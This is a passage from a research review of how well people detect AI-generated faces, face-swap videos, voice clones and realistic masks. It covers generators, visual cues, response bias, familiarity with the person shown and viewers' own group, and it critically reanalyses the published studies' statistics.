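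| Generator | Year | One face at a time | Synthetic face beside a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD (a newer GAN) | 2023 | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a diffusion model) | 2024 | 89% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% |

Faces from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, were the hardest to identify as synthetic. Small differences in the table mean little because participants saw only about 15 synthetic images from each generator before training. For example, the two groups assigned to GPT-5 scored 75% and 82% on single faces at that stage. But the gap of more than 30 points between StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is far too large to attribute to the small number of images. McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, likewise found that diffusion models produced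 less photorealistic faces than GANs.

### Why the figures differ so much

Part of this pattern is probably due to the choice of real photographs, not to generators getting worse at faces. Most of these experiments took their real faces from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN2, so StyleGAN2 faces share the framing, lighting and amateur camera work of the photographs beside them. GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion were trained on much broader material and tend to produce more polished images. A viewer can score well by noticing that some pictures look like snapshots and others like advertisements, without knowing anything about how AI makes faces. That skill would not help the moderator judge the deputy governor's official portrait, which a photographer may have lit carefully and retouched. Testing the same generators against professional portraits would show how much of the 78%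 and 89% depends on this mismatch.

Editing can also make synthetic faces harder to detect by removing their polish. Guo and colleagues used unretouched generator output, and Kim and Kim only covered one corner of every image with a white patch. Kramer and colleagues removed the difference in polish by hand, and their participants detected far fewer of the synthetic faces. Editing can't be credited with the whole difference, because they used DALL·E rather than one of the later generators and had no unedited pictures for comparison. Anyone can add a little blur and dull the colours, however, and Guo and colleagues point out that people screenshot, crop and compress images as they repost them, which may hide the polish unintentionally. The images a moderator reviews are probably more like Kramer and colleagues' edited pictures than fresh output from GPT-5.

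Researchers also choose which synthetic faces to show. Ivory and Nightingale (2026) describe how the makers of the Firefly and StyleGAN2 sets inspected the images and discarded those with obvious flaws. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used Stable Diffusion faces that viewers had reliably judged to be AI-generated in an earlier test, because the experiment required faces that people would recognise as artificial. Either choice can suit an experiment, but a detection rate from one kind of set is a poor guide to the rate for the other. Somebody who needs a single convincing profile picture can generate fifty and keep the best, so sets screened for flaws better represent a careful forger's work. Unscreened images are closer to what a spammer would produce when filling a thousand accounts automatically.

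Cropping removes evidence, since many of the mistakes that GANs make are in the hair, earrings and background. Two things may explain why the grey ovals in Sulimani and colleagues' experiment weren't harder to judge. Participants saw each face three times, which may have made up for the lost evidence, or the website's faces may have been easy to begin with. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

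Viewing time seems to matter less than one might think. Ivory and colleagues' participants did better in 2.75 seconds than Kramer's did with unlimited time, and Ivory and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on a rapid impression than on careful inspection. The two studies used different faces, though, so testing the effect of time would require an experiment that varied it for the same faces. In Kim and Kim's test, where nobody had to hurry, phone users answered in about three seconds on average. People on computers were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than people on phones. Accuracy also fell by 0.6 points for each year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. Participants chose their own device, so the screen may not fully explain the differences between phones and computers.

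Detection may also depend on what viewers expect. Every participant in these experiments knew that some of the faces were synthetic, while somebody scrolling through a feed usually has no such warning. Ivory and colleagues think that laboratory results may therefore overstate how often people notice synthetic faces in ordinary life. A moderator reviewing a flagged account is in a position closer to that of the participants. Examples can shift expectations too. Ivory and colleagues, and Kim and Kim, gave participants a few practice faces with the right answers. Kramer and colleagues gave no feedback, but they included four badly distorted faces to check that participants were paying attention, and these may have led people to expect synthetic faces to look obviously wrong. Ivory and colleagues cite a similar effect with voices, in which listeners judged real voices less real when they heard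 them among good clones than among cruder synthetic speech.

### New papers, old generators

Recent papers can still use faces from older generators. Washburn, Lin and colleagues used StyleGAN2 for *When fakes feel real*, published in October 2026. They picked the best-looking faces from a large pool, put all faces on a plain grey background, and asked 147 people in a brain scanner to rate how real each one looked, from −5 (certainly fake) to +5 (certainly real). Adults under 40 gave the synthetic faces an average of 0.43 and the photographs 0.18. Adults over 60 gave the synthetic faces 1.28 and the photographs 0.17. Both groups therefore showed AI hyperrealism, rating synthetic faces as more real than photographs, and the effect was much stronger in the older group.

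Washburn and colleagues describe this as a finding about "present-day" AI faces and current tools. Their experiment doesn't support that, because the generator was about six years old and faces from at least some newer generators are easier for viewers to detect. Other recent work has the same limitation. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) illustrates a new training study with faces from StyleGAN3, and *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* describes synthetic faces simply as the product of GANs.

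Researchers have decent reasons to keep using these faces: the sets are free, others have tested them on many viewers, and fake accounts on social media do use GAN portraits. If the young woman's profile picture came from StyleGAN2, the 2022 result still describes the moderator's chances fairly well. But these papers don't measure how well the moderator would do with a picture from this year's generators. The newest generator in any of these experiments, GPT-5's image generator, dates from August 2025, and several newer models have come out since.

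Results vary a good deal even for a single generator. Guo and colleagues list earlier experiments that used only StyleGAN2 faces, in which untrained viewers' accuracy ranged from 44% to 60%. Because the generator was the same, the spread must come from differences in the images, participants and procedure.

### Which cues work

When researchers ask people how they decided whether a face was real, skin texture is one of the most common answers. Two thirds of participants in a study by Sulimani and colleagues mentioned texture, such as smooth skin or missing blemishes. The next most common answers were gut feeling (44%), particular features such as the eyes or eyebrows (37%), and symmetry or spacing (35%).

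People can often mention a cue that doesn't help them. Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much they had used each of eight attributes, then checked which answers went with higher accuracy. Participants said they had relied most on image quality, but this had no reliable connection with accuracy. Neither did the liveliness of the eyes, symmetry, proportion, attractiveness or familiarity. Only participants who said they had paid more attention to smooth skin were reliably more accurate. Kim and Kim found something similar among phone users. Those who said they had looked at texture scored 4 percentage points higher than others of the same age and sex who otherwise used the same cues, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Those who used gut feeling scored 1.9 points higher, but that advantage disappeared once Kim and Kim also adjusted for confidence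 and experience with AI.

These are people's own reports, given once at the end, and nobody can be sure that participants used the cues they named. Perhaps people with a good eye for synthetic faces notice skin texture as one result of it. But the annotations by Guo and colleagues suggest that the cue is real for some generators. Their annotators recorded the visible flaws in 100 images from each generator:

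| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly smooth skin | None | Over 50% | 1–20% |
| Overly perfect, idealised look | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Hair that merges with the skin | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | None | None |
| Mismatched earrings (where the face has earrings) | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |

Checking for mismatched earrings helps viewers spot faces made by StyleGAN2 but not those made by GPT-5. Smooth skin is a useful sign only for GPT-5, and only a minority of its faces had it. This difference also helps explain why untrained viewers do better with the newer generators, since they can notice an idealised look at a glance but have to search for a mismatched earring. StyleGAN3 leaves small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that viewers can hardly see without enlarging the picture.

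The moderator doesn't know which generator, if any, made a picture. Phone cameras and beauty filters smooth the skin in genuine pictures, so a moderator who relies on smoothness will wrongly accuse some real people. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, the participants who used skin smoothness most were also more inclined to call faces synthetic in general. Relying on an idealised look has the same drawback, and a forger can edit that look out. The absence of flaws is even weaker evidence, because a careful forger will have discarded the flawed pictures.

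### The bias towards "real"

Stockner and colleagues found that people judge photographs more accurately than synthetic faces. The bias towards answering "real" that Kramer and colleagues and Ivory and colleagues found would produce this gap even if photographs were no easier to judge.

Ivory and colleagues connect this bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume what they see and hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious. But the experimenters had told participants that some faces were synthetic, which should have made them suspicious, yet the bias remained. A simpler explanation is that viewers look for flaws and answer "real" when they find none. If so, the bias should shrink when the flaws are easy to see. Kim and Kim's results fit this explanation. Their phone users identified 84% of the synthetic portraits, and the overall average implies that they accepted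 about 85% of the photographs, so they hardly favoured either answer.

Sulimani and colleagues' results fit less well. Their participants were no more accurate than Ivory's but showed no bias (c = 0.003). Repeated viewing may have made them more suspicious, or any face shown as a grey oval without hair may look a little artificial. Whatever the cause, the bias is not a fixed trait of human viewers, so a platform could not correct it with a standard adjustment.

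### Does confidence track accuracy?

A moderator may feel sure that the young woman is synthetic. Studies appear to contradict each other on how reliable that feeling is, partly because they measure different things.

Ivory and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence after every face on a scale from one to five. Ratings averaged 3.83 for right answers and 3.51 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer has the higher rating about 59% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if people had no insight into their accuracy. Confidence is therefore a slightly useful guide to accuracy, but not enough to act on alone.

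Other researchers compared people with each other, and their results conflict. Kim and Kim found that people who rated themselves good at spotting AI images scored higher, with a correlation of 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. Sulimani and colleagues found no relationship. They report a correlation of −0.46 with a p-value of .740, which can't both be right for 54 people. The correlation is probably a misprint for −0.046, which would give that p-value. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) found that the people who made the most errors were the most confident, the opposite of Kim and Kim's result.

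Differences between the generators may explain the conflict. Miller and colleagues' participants judged StyleGAN2 faces, which have few of the signs that people associate with AI. Sulimani and colleagues report that those participants used facial features as cues but drew the wrong conclusions from them. A person who consistently applies a misleading rule will be both confident and wrong. Unedited ChatGPT and Imagen portraits often do look too smooth and too much like paintings, as many people expect of AI faces, so people who trust that expectation do well. Nobody has tested this explanation by showing the same people both kinds of face. If it is right, confidence depends on what a person has learned to look for and becomes misleading when the generators change. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports a similar warning from researchers that well-known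 examples of flawed AI faces give people false confidence about the most advanced systems.

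## Does knowing the depicted person help in spotting a fake?

Suppose the moderator has a colleague who grew up in the deputy governor's province and has watched him on local television for years. The colleague will recognise the deputy governor far more reliably than she can, because he has learned how that face varies. It is less clear whether he would also notice a synthetic picture of the man, and Kramer and colleagues describe two opposed predictions.

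Knowing a face may make a viewer quicker to notice when something about it is wrong. Earlier studies found that people detect even small changes to familiar faces. Biometric Update's *Humans more likely to notice fakes among familiar faces, research suggests* (2024) describes preliminary work by Sascha Frühholz of the University of Oslo, who used synthetic faces that resembled an original to varying degrees. When the resemblance was only partial, participants were stricter about accepting a celebrity's face than a stranger's. They accepted a stranger's face slightly more than half the time even when it was only 40% similar to the original.

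The other prediction is that familiarity makes viewers more tolerant of variation in a face. The colleague has seen the deputy governor tired, sunburnt, badly lit and ten years younger, and has learned to recognise him each time. He may accept a synthetic picture as one more variation. Kramer and colleagues cite evidence that people who know a face find all pictures of it a better likeness than people who don't know it.

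Each prediction could be right for a different kind of fake. Frühholz's participants judged identity, and the altered faces differed from the real person's. If a generator gets the likeness right, the only remaining flaws may be in the skin or the lighting, and knowing the person may not help viewers see them.

### Synthetic pictures of celebrities

For their second experiment, Kramer and colleagues found a photograph of each of their 100 celebrities and had ChatGPT make a new image of the person in a different pose. They again edited the new images by hand to match the photographs. Each of 115 participants judged 50 photographs and 50 synthetic images, and never saw both versions of the same celebrity. The question above each image named the person, for example "Is this a real photo or a computer-generated image of Paul ..." After each answer, participants rated from one to seven how familiar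 they had been with that person's appearance before the experiment.

Overall accuracy was 52%, no better than guessing. Kramer and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate accuracy at each end of the familiarity scale. With the least familiar celebrities, participants accepted 59% of the photographs as real and detected 34% of the synthetic images. With the most familiar, they accepted 79% of the photographs but detected only 29% of the synthetic images. The raw answers in the *Supplementary Materials* show the same tendency to answer "real" more often as familiarity rises. The evidence for this tendency is strong for photographs and weaker for synthetic images, where the model gives a 96% probability that familiarity lowered detection by any amount.

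People seem to have been slightly better at separating synthetic images from photographs when they knew the face, but they were also more trusting, and for synthetic images the greater trust outweighed the improvement. With synthetic images as the signal, d′ rises from −0.18 for the least familiar faces to 0.25 for the most familiar, while c, the bias towards "real", roughly doubles from 0.32 to 0.68. Kramer and colleagues do not report these values, which are rough calculations from their model's estimates. A colleague who behaved like these participants would mistake far fewer genuine pictures for fakes than the moderator would, but would miss slightly more fakes.

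Some of the difference may come from the images. While preparing them, Kramer and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT seemed to produce better likenesses of the most famous people, presumably because its training data included more pictures of them. Their model allowed for some celebrities being harder to judge than others, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The photographs also came from Google Images, so fans may have recognised specific pictures they had seen before. That would make them more likely to accept the photographs as real, even if knowing the face did not help.

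Familiarity may also change where people look. Viewers who know a face rely more on the eyes, nose and mouth to recognise it. Kramer and colleagues suggest that they may do the same when judging whether a face is real, though nobody has tested this. If they do, the colleague could miss a mistake in the hair or background that the moderator notices.

### Adding genuine photographs for comparison

The third experiment, with 127 new participants, placed each image between two other pictures of the same celebrity, both labelled "real photograph". Participants judged only the middle image. The labelled photographs raised the estimated detection of synthetic images from 32% to 56% and lowered the acceptance of photographs from 70% to 62%. Average d′ was 0.46, compared with 0.10 in the second experiment.

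Much of the improvement in detection came from greater suspicion. Detection would still have risen to about 48% if participants had only lost some of their bias towards "real", without getting any better at telling real images from fake ones. The labels may have contributed to this, since an unlabelled picture looks questionable between two labelled ones.

The model's estimates also show the combined effect of reference photographs and familiarity. The last two columns below come from the same kind of rough calculation as before, and a positive c means a bias towards answering "real".

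| Reference photographs | Familiarity | Photographs accepted | Synthetic images detected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest | 59% | 34% | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| None | Highest | 79% | 29% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Two, labelled | Lowest | 55% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Two, labelled | Highest | 69% | 57% | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Two genuine photographs of a celebrity raised the sensitivity (d′) of people who hardly knew the celebrity to that of people who knew the celebrity well but had no photographs. The people who hardly knew the celebrity but had the photographs also showed no bias towards "real". The estimates are imprecise and come from different groups of participants, so the exact match is probably luck. But the moderator has some reason to think that finding two photographs of the deputy governor that she can trust could make up for not knowing him, at least with still pictures.

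Kramer and colleagues think the photographs helped because participants could compare the person's appearance directly instead of relying on memory. Participants may instead have compared the style of the photographs. All of them were publicity shots, so the outer two showed how skin and flash normally look in that kind of photograph. This would explain why people who barely knew the celebrity benefited as much as fans did. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting genuine photographs of somebody else on either side. If participants were comparing style, these photographs would help almost as much.

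The fourth experiment removed the labels, because online nobody guarantees that the other pictures are genuine. Its 120 participants saw three pictures of a celebrity and had to pick out the synthetic one or say that all three were real. They were right 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four answers. This comparison is generous, because half the line-ups contained only photographs, so always answering "all real" would have scored 50%.

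Participants showed some ability to spot the fake, finding the synthetic image in 33% of the line-ups that had one. They also accused a photograph in half of the all-real line-ups, and somebody who accused a picture that often but chose it at random would find the synthetic image about 17% of the time. Familiarity helped a little in line-ups with a synthetic image, raising the model's estimate of detection from 22% to 31%. Its effect on the all-real line-ups is unclear, because the paper reports an odds ratio that implies no improvement but predicted accuracies that rise from 44% to 55%.

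### Face swaps in silent video

Familiarity seems to help more with video. In *Conspiracy thinking and social media use* (Nas and de Kleijn, 2024), 130 participants, mostly Leiden University students, judged 174 short clips from Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity interviews and face swaps made from them. They also said whether they knew the celebrity in each clip. They correctly identified 79% of the face swaps and 82% of the genuine clips. Knowing the celebrity raised the odds of a correct answer by 124%, which would raise a person's accuracy from 75% to 87%. In Kramer and colleagues' second experiment, going from the lowest to the highest familiarity raised the odds by only about 35%.

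Nas and de Kleijn conclude that people recognise deepfakes better when the person depicted is familiar, but their analysis combines face swaps with genuine clips. Familiarity could have helped only with the genuine clips, as it did in Kramer's second experiment. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two thirds of the clips were face swaps, so answering "real" more often would have lost more correct answers than it gained. This reasoning assumes that participants recognised the celebrities about as often in the face swaps as in the genuine clips, but the paper does not report whether they did.

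The design may have given familiar viewers extra help. For nearly every celebrity, participants saw one genuine clip and two face swaps made from it, in random order among the other clips, so the same room and clothes could appear three times with three different faces. Anyone might notice that something was wrong, but somebody who knew the celebrity would also know which face was the original. Moderators would rarely have this help because they seldom see both a fake and its source.

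In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) conclude that familiarity offered no protection, which appears to contradict the Leiden result. They showed 24 people silent clips of well-known figures and of three unnamed actors whom participants had seen only in a short introductory video. Participants accepted 32% of the manipulated clips of familiar people and 20% of those of the actors. But they also accepted more of the genuine clips of familiar people, 90% against 72% for the actors. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8 for familiar people and 1.4 for the actors. As with the celebrity pictures, participants were slightly better at telling real from fake when they knew the person, and much more inclined to accept what they saw as genuine. Arisoy and colleagues describe the effect as mainly a change in the direction of errors.

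This comparison is rough, partly because there were only three unfamiliar actors. Another reason is that the experimenters asked whether the speaker was, say, Barack Obama, rather than whether the clip was real. A participant who noticed the manipulation could still reasonably answer yes. The results for human look-alikes show why this wording matters. Participants rejected look-alikes of Obama, Donald Trump and Tom Cruise 92% of the time, but rejected only 68% of the manipulated clips of familiar people. Knowing a person's face protects viewers well against look-alikes, but less well against software that copies the person's own features.

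### Movement, voice and what the person would say

Kramer and colleagues suggest that familiarity may help more with video because viewers can also use the sound and check whether it matches the lips. Sound can't explain the Leiden result, because those clips were silent. The advantage there must have come from what viewers saw, and movement is an obvious candidate. The movements in a face swap are the actor's, so the colleague might notice that the deputy governor never tilts his head that way. The head shape and hair are also the actor's, and a familiar viewer could notice those even in a single frame.

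Individual mannerisms contain useful information. *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* describes a detector built from more than eight hours of video of President Zelenskyy to distinguish his way of moving and speaking from an impostor's. But software can measure such habits precisely, and a person who has watched the president for years may not be able to use them.

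Sound matters a great deal when it is available. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) gave 501 people 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, and varied how each speech was presented.

| What participants received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
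| Sound only | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

Knowing what a politician would say helps very little in spotting a fake. These participants were judging two of the most heavily covered politicians in the world, and from the words alone they did only slightly better than guessing. The 41,313 visitors to the project's website who took the same test scored 43% on transcripts, which is worse than guessing. The result depends on how plausible the invented speeches were, and supporters might reject a cruder forgery at once. But a forger can announce a false closing time for polling stations in ordinary words.

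Groh and colleagues did not test unfamiliar speakers, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit of sound came from knowing the voices. Another of their experiments gives a better indication. They replaced the soundtracks of some genuine speeches with a voice actor reading the same words. The actor's voice was real human speech with no synthetic flaws to find, so listeners probably had to rely on knowing how the president sounds. They identified the actor about 85% of the time from sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when the genuine footage was also playing, apparently because seeing the president's real face made the wrong voice more believable.

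Voice cloning weakens this defence. In a further experiment, participants detected 83% of deepfakes when a voice actor supplied the speech, but 72% when software trained on the presidents' voices generated it. People also notice much less when nobody asks them to look for fakes. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. These participants expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones.

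In Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants judged videos of public figures and ticked the cues they had used, including what they already knew about the person or event. When participants cited this prior knowledge, their reported accuracy was 61% on deepfakes and 62% on genuine videos, below the overall rates of 72% and 79%. The 62% can't be an ordinary percentage, because it would leave 157 correct answers among the 147 genuine videos for which participants did not cite prior knowledge. The study therefore can't show whether prior knowledge helped or misled people, and it included no unfamiliar speakers for comparison.

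### Friends, relatives and local politicians

Seeing a famous person on screen is a poor substitute for knowing them. A film fan may have seen an actor's face thousands of times, but mostly with makeup, lighting and editing. Someone who works with a person every day also sees their unflattering angles and ordinary gestures.

Tauscher, Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *EEG-based Analysis of the Impact of Familiarity*, recorded the electrical brain activity of five viewers watching genuine clips and face swaps, some of which showed people the viewers had worked with for more than two years. A computer could distinguish the swaps from the genuine clips using these recordings if the viewer knew at least one of the two people combined in the swap.

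This is suggestive, but Tauscher and colleagues measured brain responses and did not test whether viewers could identify the fakes. A viewer's brain may respond to an odd combination of two colleagues without the viewer thinking that the video is synthetic. Each viewer also saw the same 20 clips repeatedly, so the computer may have partly learned to distinguish particular clips.

Research on voices gives some reason to expect that people who know the speaker are better at spotting a fake. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026), 65 followers of two online content creators listened to an animated character speaking with a clone of a creator's voice. In their comments, followers often recognised the voice but pointed out differences from the original. They knew that the character was artificial, so the study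 did not test detection. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* proposes that a clone good enough to convince strangers may not convince a partner or close friend, but its experiments used only unfamiliar voices.

None of these studies asked people to judge synthetic images or videos of their own friends and relatives, which would be the most direct test. Kramer and colleagues' experiments are the most thorough on still pictures, but they relied on participants' own ratings of familiarity. People may have used the rating scale differently. They also rated familiarity just after judging each picture, so someone who had found an image unconvincing might have given the celebrity's face a lower familiarity rating as a result.

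The choice of celebrities may also have made familiarity look less useful than it would be for the deputy governor. Generators will have had few pictures of him to train on, so a fake may get his jaw or smile slightly wrong. The colleague might notice this, but the moderator could not without other pictures of him.

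## Does belonging to the depicted person's group help in spotting a fake?

If the next flagged video shows a polling clerk from the deputy governor's province, the clerk will be a stranger to both the moderator and the colleague who grew up there. But the colleague, unlike the moderator, has spent his life among similar faces. People recognise and match faces of their own group more accurately than faces of other groups, so he may also be better at noticing that one is synthetic.

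The effect of group membership is hard to test because generators may not render all groups equally well. A generator that learned mostly from photographs of White people may produce more convincing White faces than Black ones. As in research on face matching, an experimenter can separate differences between the images from the effect of viewers' own experience only by showing viewers from both groups the same faces from both groups. Psychologists call this a crossed design.

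### What a crossed design can separate

Imagine that experience is all that matters, and that it raises accuracy from 55% on other groups' faces to 65% on one's own. Or imagine that experience makes no difference, but the generator is so good at White faces that everyone scores 55% on them and 65% on Black faces. The two explanations predict these scores:

| | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|
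| White viewers | Experience: 65%. Generator: 55% | Experience: 55%. Generator: 65% |
| Black viewers | Experience: 55%. Generator: 55% | Experience: 65%. Generator: 65% |

Both explanations predict the same scores for Black viewers, so an experiment with only Black viewers could not show which one is true. Testing only White viewers would work only if just one explanation were true, because if both were, the effects would cancel out and White viewers would do equally well on both kinds of face.

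With all four scores, the experimenter can subtract the average of the two other-group scores from the average of the two own-group scores. The result is 10 points if experience matters and zero if only the generator does. The subtraction also removes any general difference between the two groups of viewers, such as one being younger or knowing more about AI.

However, it assumes that everyone can see a generator's mistakes equally well. If a generator draws tightly curled hair badly, Black viewers may notice and White viewers may not. But Ivory and colleagues suggest that AI hyperrealism may arise only when synthetic faces closely match the viewer's own face space. If so, a good fake could most easily fool the people who know the depicted group best.

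### A survey of 2,016 Americans

Participants in most experiments know that they are looking for fakes. To avoid this, Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Misinformation*, told 2,016 American adults that the survey was about communication styles. Each participant watched two ten-second clips and rated features such as the speaker's tone and gaze. They also guessed the speaker's age and gender, and whether the speaker was White or a person of colour. After these questions, the researchers explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the person in each clip had been real.

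Participants were right 51% of the time. The paper's counts imply that they accepted about 72% of the fakes and 73% of the genuine clips, so as a group they hardly distinguished between them.

Lovato and colleagues compared groups using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely answers match the truth. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

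| Viewers | Speaker, as the viewer saw them | Correlation | Clips judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.052 | 1,372 |
| White | Person of colour | −0.054 | 1,143 |
| People of colour | Person of colour | 0.086 | 708 |
| People of colour | White | Not listed | Not listed |

If half the clips are fake and viewers give both answers equally often, the proportion correct is (1 + correlation) / 2. On clips of people of colour, viewers of colour were therefore right about 54% of the time and White viewers about 47%. The true figures are probably slightly closer to 50%, because participants answered "real" much more often than "fake". Neither group did much better or worse than guessing, but the difference between them is unlikely to be chance alone, since viewers of colour scored higher in 99% of the researchers' random resamples of their data.

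Lovato and colleagues conclude that people are generally better at judging speakers who resemble them, and they build a model of how users might correct each other on that basis. They reasoned that if some groups' deepfakes were better made, everyone would have been less accurate on those clips. Checking this requires the score of viewers of colour on clips of White people, which the paper does not list because its table includes only differences that passed a threshold. That score should be about 0.19 if clips of people of colour were harder for everyone, and below 0.086 if experience was responsible. The paper reports only that White participants were the one racial group with a reliable own-group advantage, and that participants of colour were more accurate overall.

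Some groups of viewers may be better at spotting fakes in general, as the survey found for age. Participants aged 18 to 29 scored 0.117 on speakers they took to be 30 to 49, while participants who were themselves 30 to 49 scored −0.004. The younger participants were evidently better whether or not the speaker was their own age. People of colour in the United States are younger on average than White people, so age may explain part of the racial difference. Lovato and colleagues acknowledge that factors such as social media use could also be involved.

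The racial labels are a further weakness. Each viewer decided whether a speaker was a person of colour, so two viewers could label the same clip differently. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 19 raters guessed the race of synthetic faces made from prompts that specified it. Their guesses matched the prompt for 96% of Asian, 97% of Black and 89% of White faces, but much less often for Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. The survey's categories were also so broad that a Hispanic viewer watching an Indian speaker counted as a match, although the experience account gives no reason to expect this viewer to have an advantage.

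The clips came from a collection that Facebook released in 2019 for a deepfake detection contest. The collection's makers had deliberately degraded some of the clips with blur, noise or a cartoon dog filter. Participants who thought a clip was fake had to answer that the person was "fictionally created for this video", which poorly describes a face swap between two real people.

The paper's overall correlation of 0.334 is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that participants were right about two thirds of the time, not 51%, and every subgroup score in the paper is below 0.15. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, since 0.0334 would fit the subgroup scores.

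### Silicone masks in York and Kyoto

The clearest crossed test of real against artificial faces used photographs of people in silicone masks rather than AI-generated faces. Such masks are realistic enough that criminals have used them as disguises. *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, each with 60 people in York and 60 in Kyoto. Participants saw a masked face beside a real face of the same race and had to say which person was wearing the mask. Half the participants in each city saw only Western faces and the other half only Asian faces. Some pairs contained a crude party mask instead, which almost everyone spotted.

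When the pictures disappeared after half a second, participants judged 66% of the realistic masks correctly. Those judging another race took longer to answer (1.20 seconds on average, compared with 0.98) but were not reliably less accurate. In the second experiment, the pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered, and accuracy on realistic masks rose to 81%. Participants judging another race were again slower (1.79 seconds, compared with 1.34). Sanders and colleagues report that this time these participants were also about five percentage points less accurate on the realistic masks (p = 0.035).

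The averages printed for the second experiment contradict this. Across both kinds of mask, accuracy was 88.6% for own-race faces and 91.0% for other-race faces. If those figures were right, participants would have taken longer and made fewer mistakes when judging another race, as one would expect if they were simply being careful.

The two labels are probably swapped. The paper's statistical tests imply that realistic masks lowered accuracy, relative to crude ones, more in the other-race condition than in the own-race one. Since everyone was nearly perfect on the crude masks, accuracy on the realistic masks must have been lower in the other-race condition, as Sanders and colleagues say. For the first experiment, the same check gives a result that matches the printed averages. The other-race disadvantage is therefore probably real, but a five-point difference with a p-value of 0.035 is modest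 evidence.

Each race's faces were own-race for participants in one city and other-race for those in the other, so the difference can't be due to one set of masks being better. Every pair contained exactly one mask, so a bias towards answering "real" could not affect the score. This is good evidence that an other-race effect can extend beyond recognising identity to judging whether a face is real.

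Sanders and colleagues offer two explanations, which resemble the two accounts of the other-race effect in identity judgements. Viewers may be less sensitive to how faces of another group normally vary. Or they may see members of another group as less human, which would make a face harder to tell from a mask. In an experiment Sanders and colleagues cite, participants saw blends of human and doll faces as less human when they believed the faces belonged to another social group.

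### Suspicion of unfamiliar faces

Moderators rarely see a real face and a fake one side by side. An earlier study by much the same team, *Hyper-realistic face masks* (2017), was closer to their situation. Experimenters stopped 407 students on campuses in York and Kyoto and asked them about a man sitting on a bench, five or twenty metres away. Some saw his real face, some a realistic mask and some an obvious party mask. After a few other questions, the experimenters told each student that the man might be wearing a mask, and asked whether he was.

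Students were more likely to say that a man of another race was wearing a mask, whether he was or not. From five metres, 22.5% of them mistook a real face of another race for a mask, compared with 2.5% for a face of their own race. The paper's statistics imply that, with the two distances combined, students correctly identified realistic masks about 55% of the time when the face was of another race and about 30% of the time when it was of their own.

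Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for other-race faces and 1.4 for own-race faces, though the own-race value is very imprecise because only two students mistook an own-race face for a mask. So the students may have been slightly worse at telling masks from real faces when the faces were of another race, but the main difference was that they were more suspicious of those faces. The researchers suggest that students took into account how rarely they saw Western faces on campus in Kyoto. People may look for an explanation when they see an unusual face.

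If the same happens with synthetic faces, a moderator who rarely sees people from the deputy governor's province might catch more fakes but also mistake more of its real residents for fakes. Counting only the fakes she caught would make her look better than her colleague. The American survey's combined scores can't show whether this happened there, because they don't separate missed fakes from real faces judged to be fake.

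### White faces and AI hyperrealism

The best evidence that generators work better for some groups comes from StyleGAN2. Miller and colleagues reanalysed the answers from the 315 people in Nightingale and Farid's 2022 experiment, this time separating White faces from all others.

| | Synthetic faces judged real | Photographs judged real |
|---|---|---|
| White faces | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Other faces | 50.5% | 51.3% |

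Participants showed AI hyperrealism, judging synthetic faces to be real more often than photographs, for White faces but not for the others. With equal numbers of photographs and synthetic faces, their accuracy works out to about 41% on White faces and 50% on the others. Although 73% of the participants were White, this does not show that people are worst at judging their own group, because the generator could account for the difference.

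Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, each of whom judged 50 synthetic faces and 50 photographs. The participants judged 66% of the synthetic faces and 51% of the photographs to be real. All of them were White Americans, because the researchers wanted to exclude other-race effects. The experiment therefore can't show whether people of other groups would have been fooled as often.

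According to a footnote to the paper, White and non-White participants in the 2022 data did not differ reliably in how often they judged White synthetic faces, or photographs of White people, to be real. This is the closest thing to a direct test with AI-made faces, and it showed no advantage for viewers of the same group. It also counts against the idea that hyperrealism depends on the viewer's own group, although "non-White" is another broad label and covered only about 85 participants.

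But the experience account would not necessarily predict a difference on White faces. Non-White people in a mostly White country see White faces all the time, and Stelter's Black American participants remembered them as well as they remembered Black faces. Non-White faces, which the footnote does not cover, would be a better test because the White participants may have had much less experience of them.

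### Does the training data explain it?

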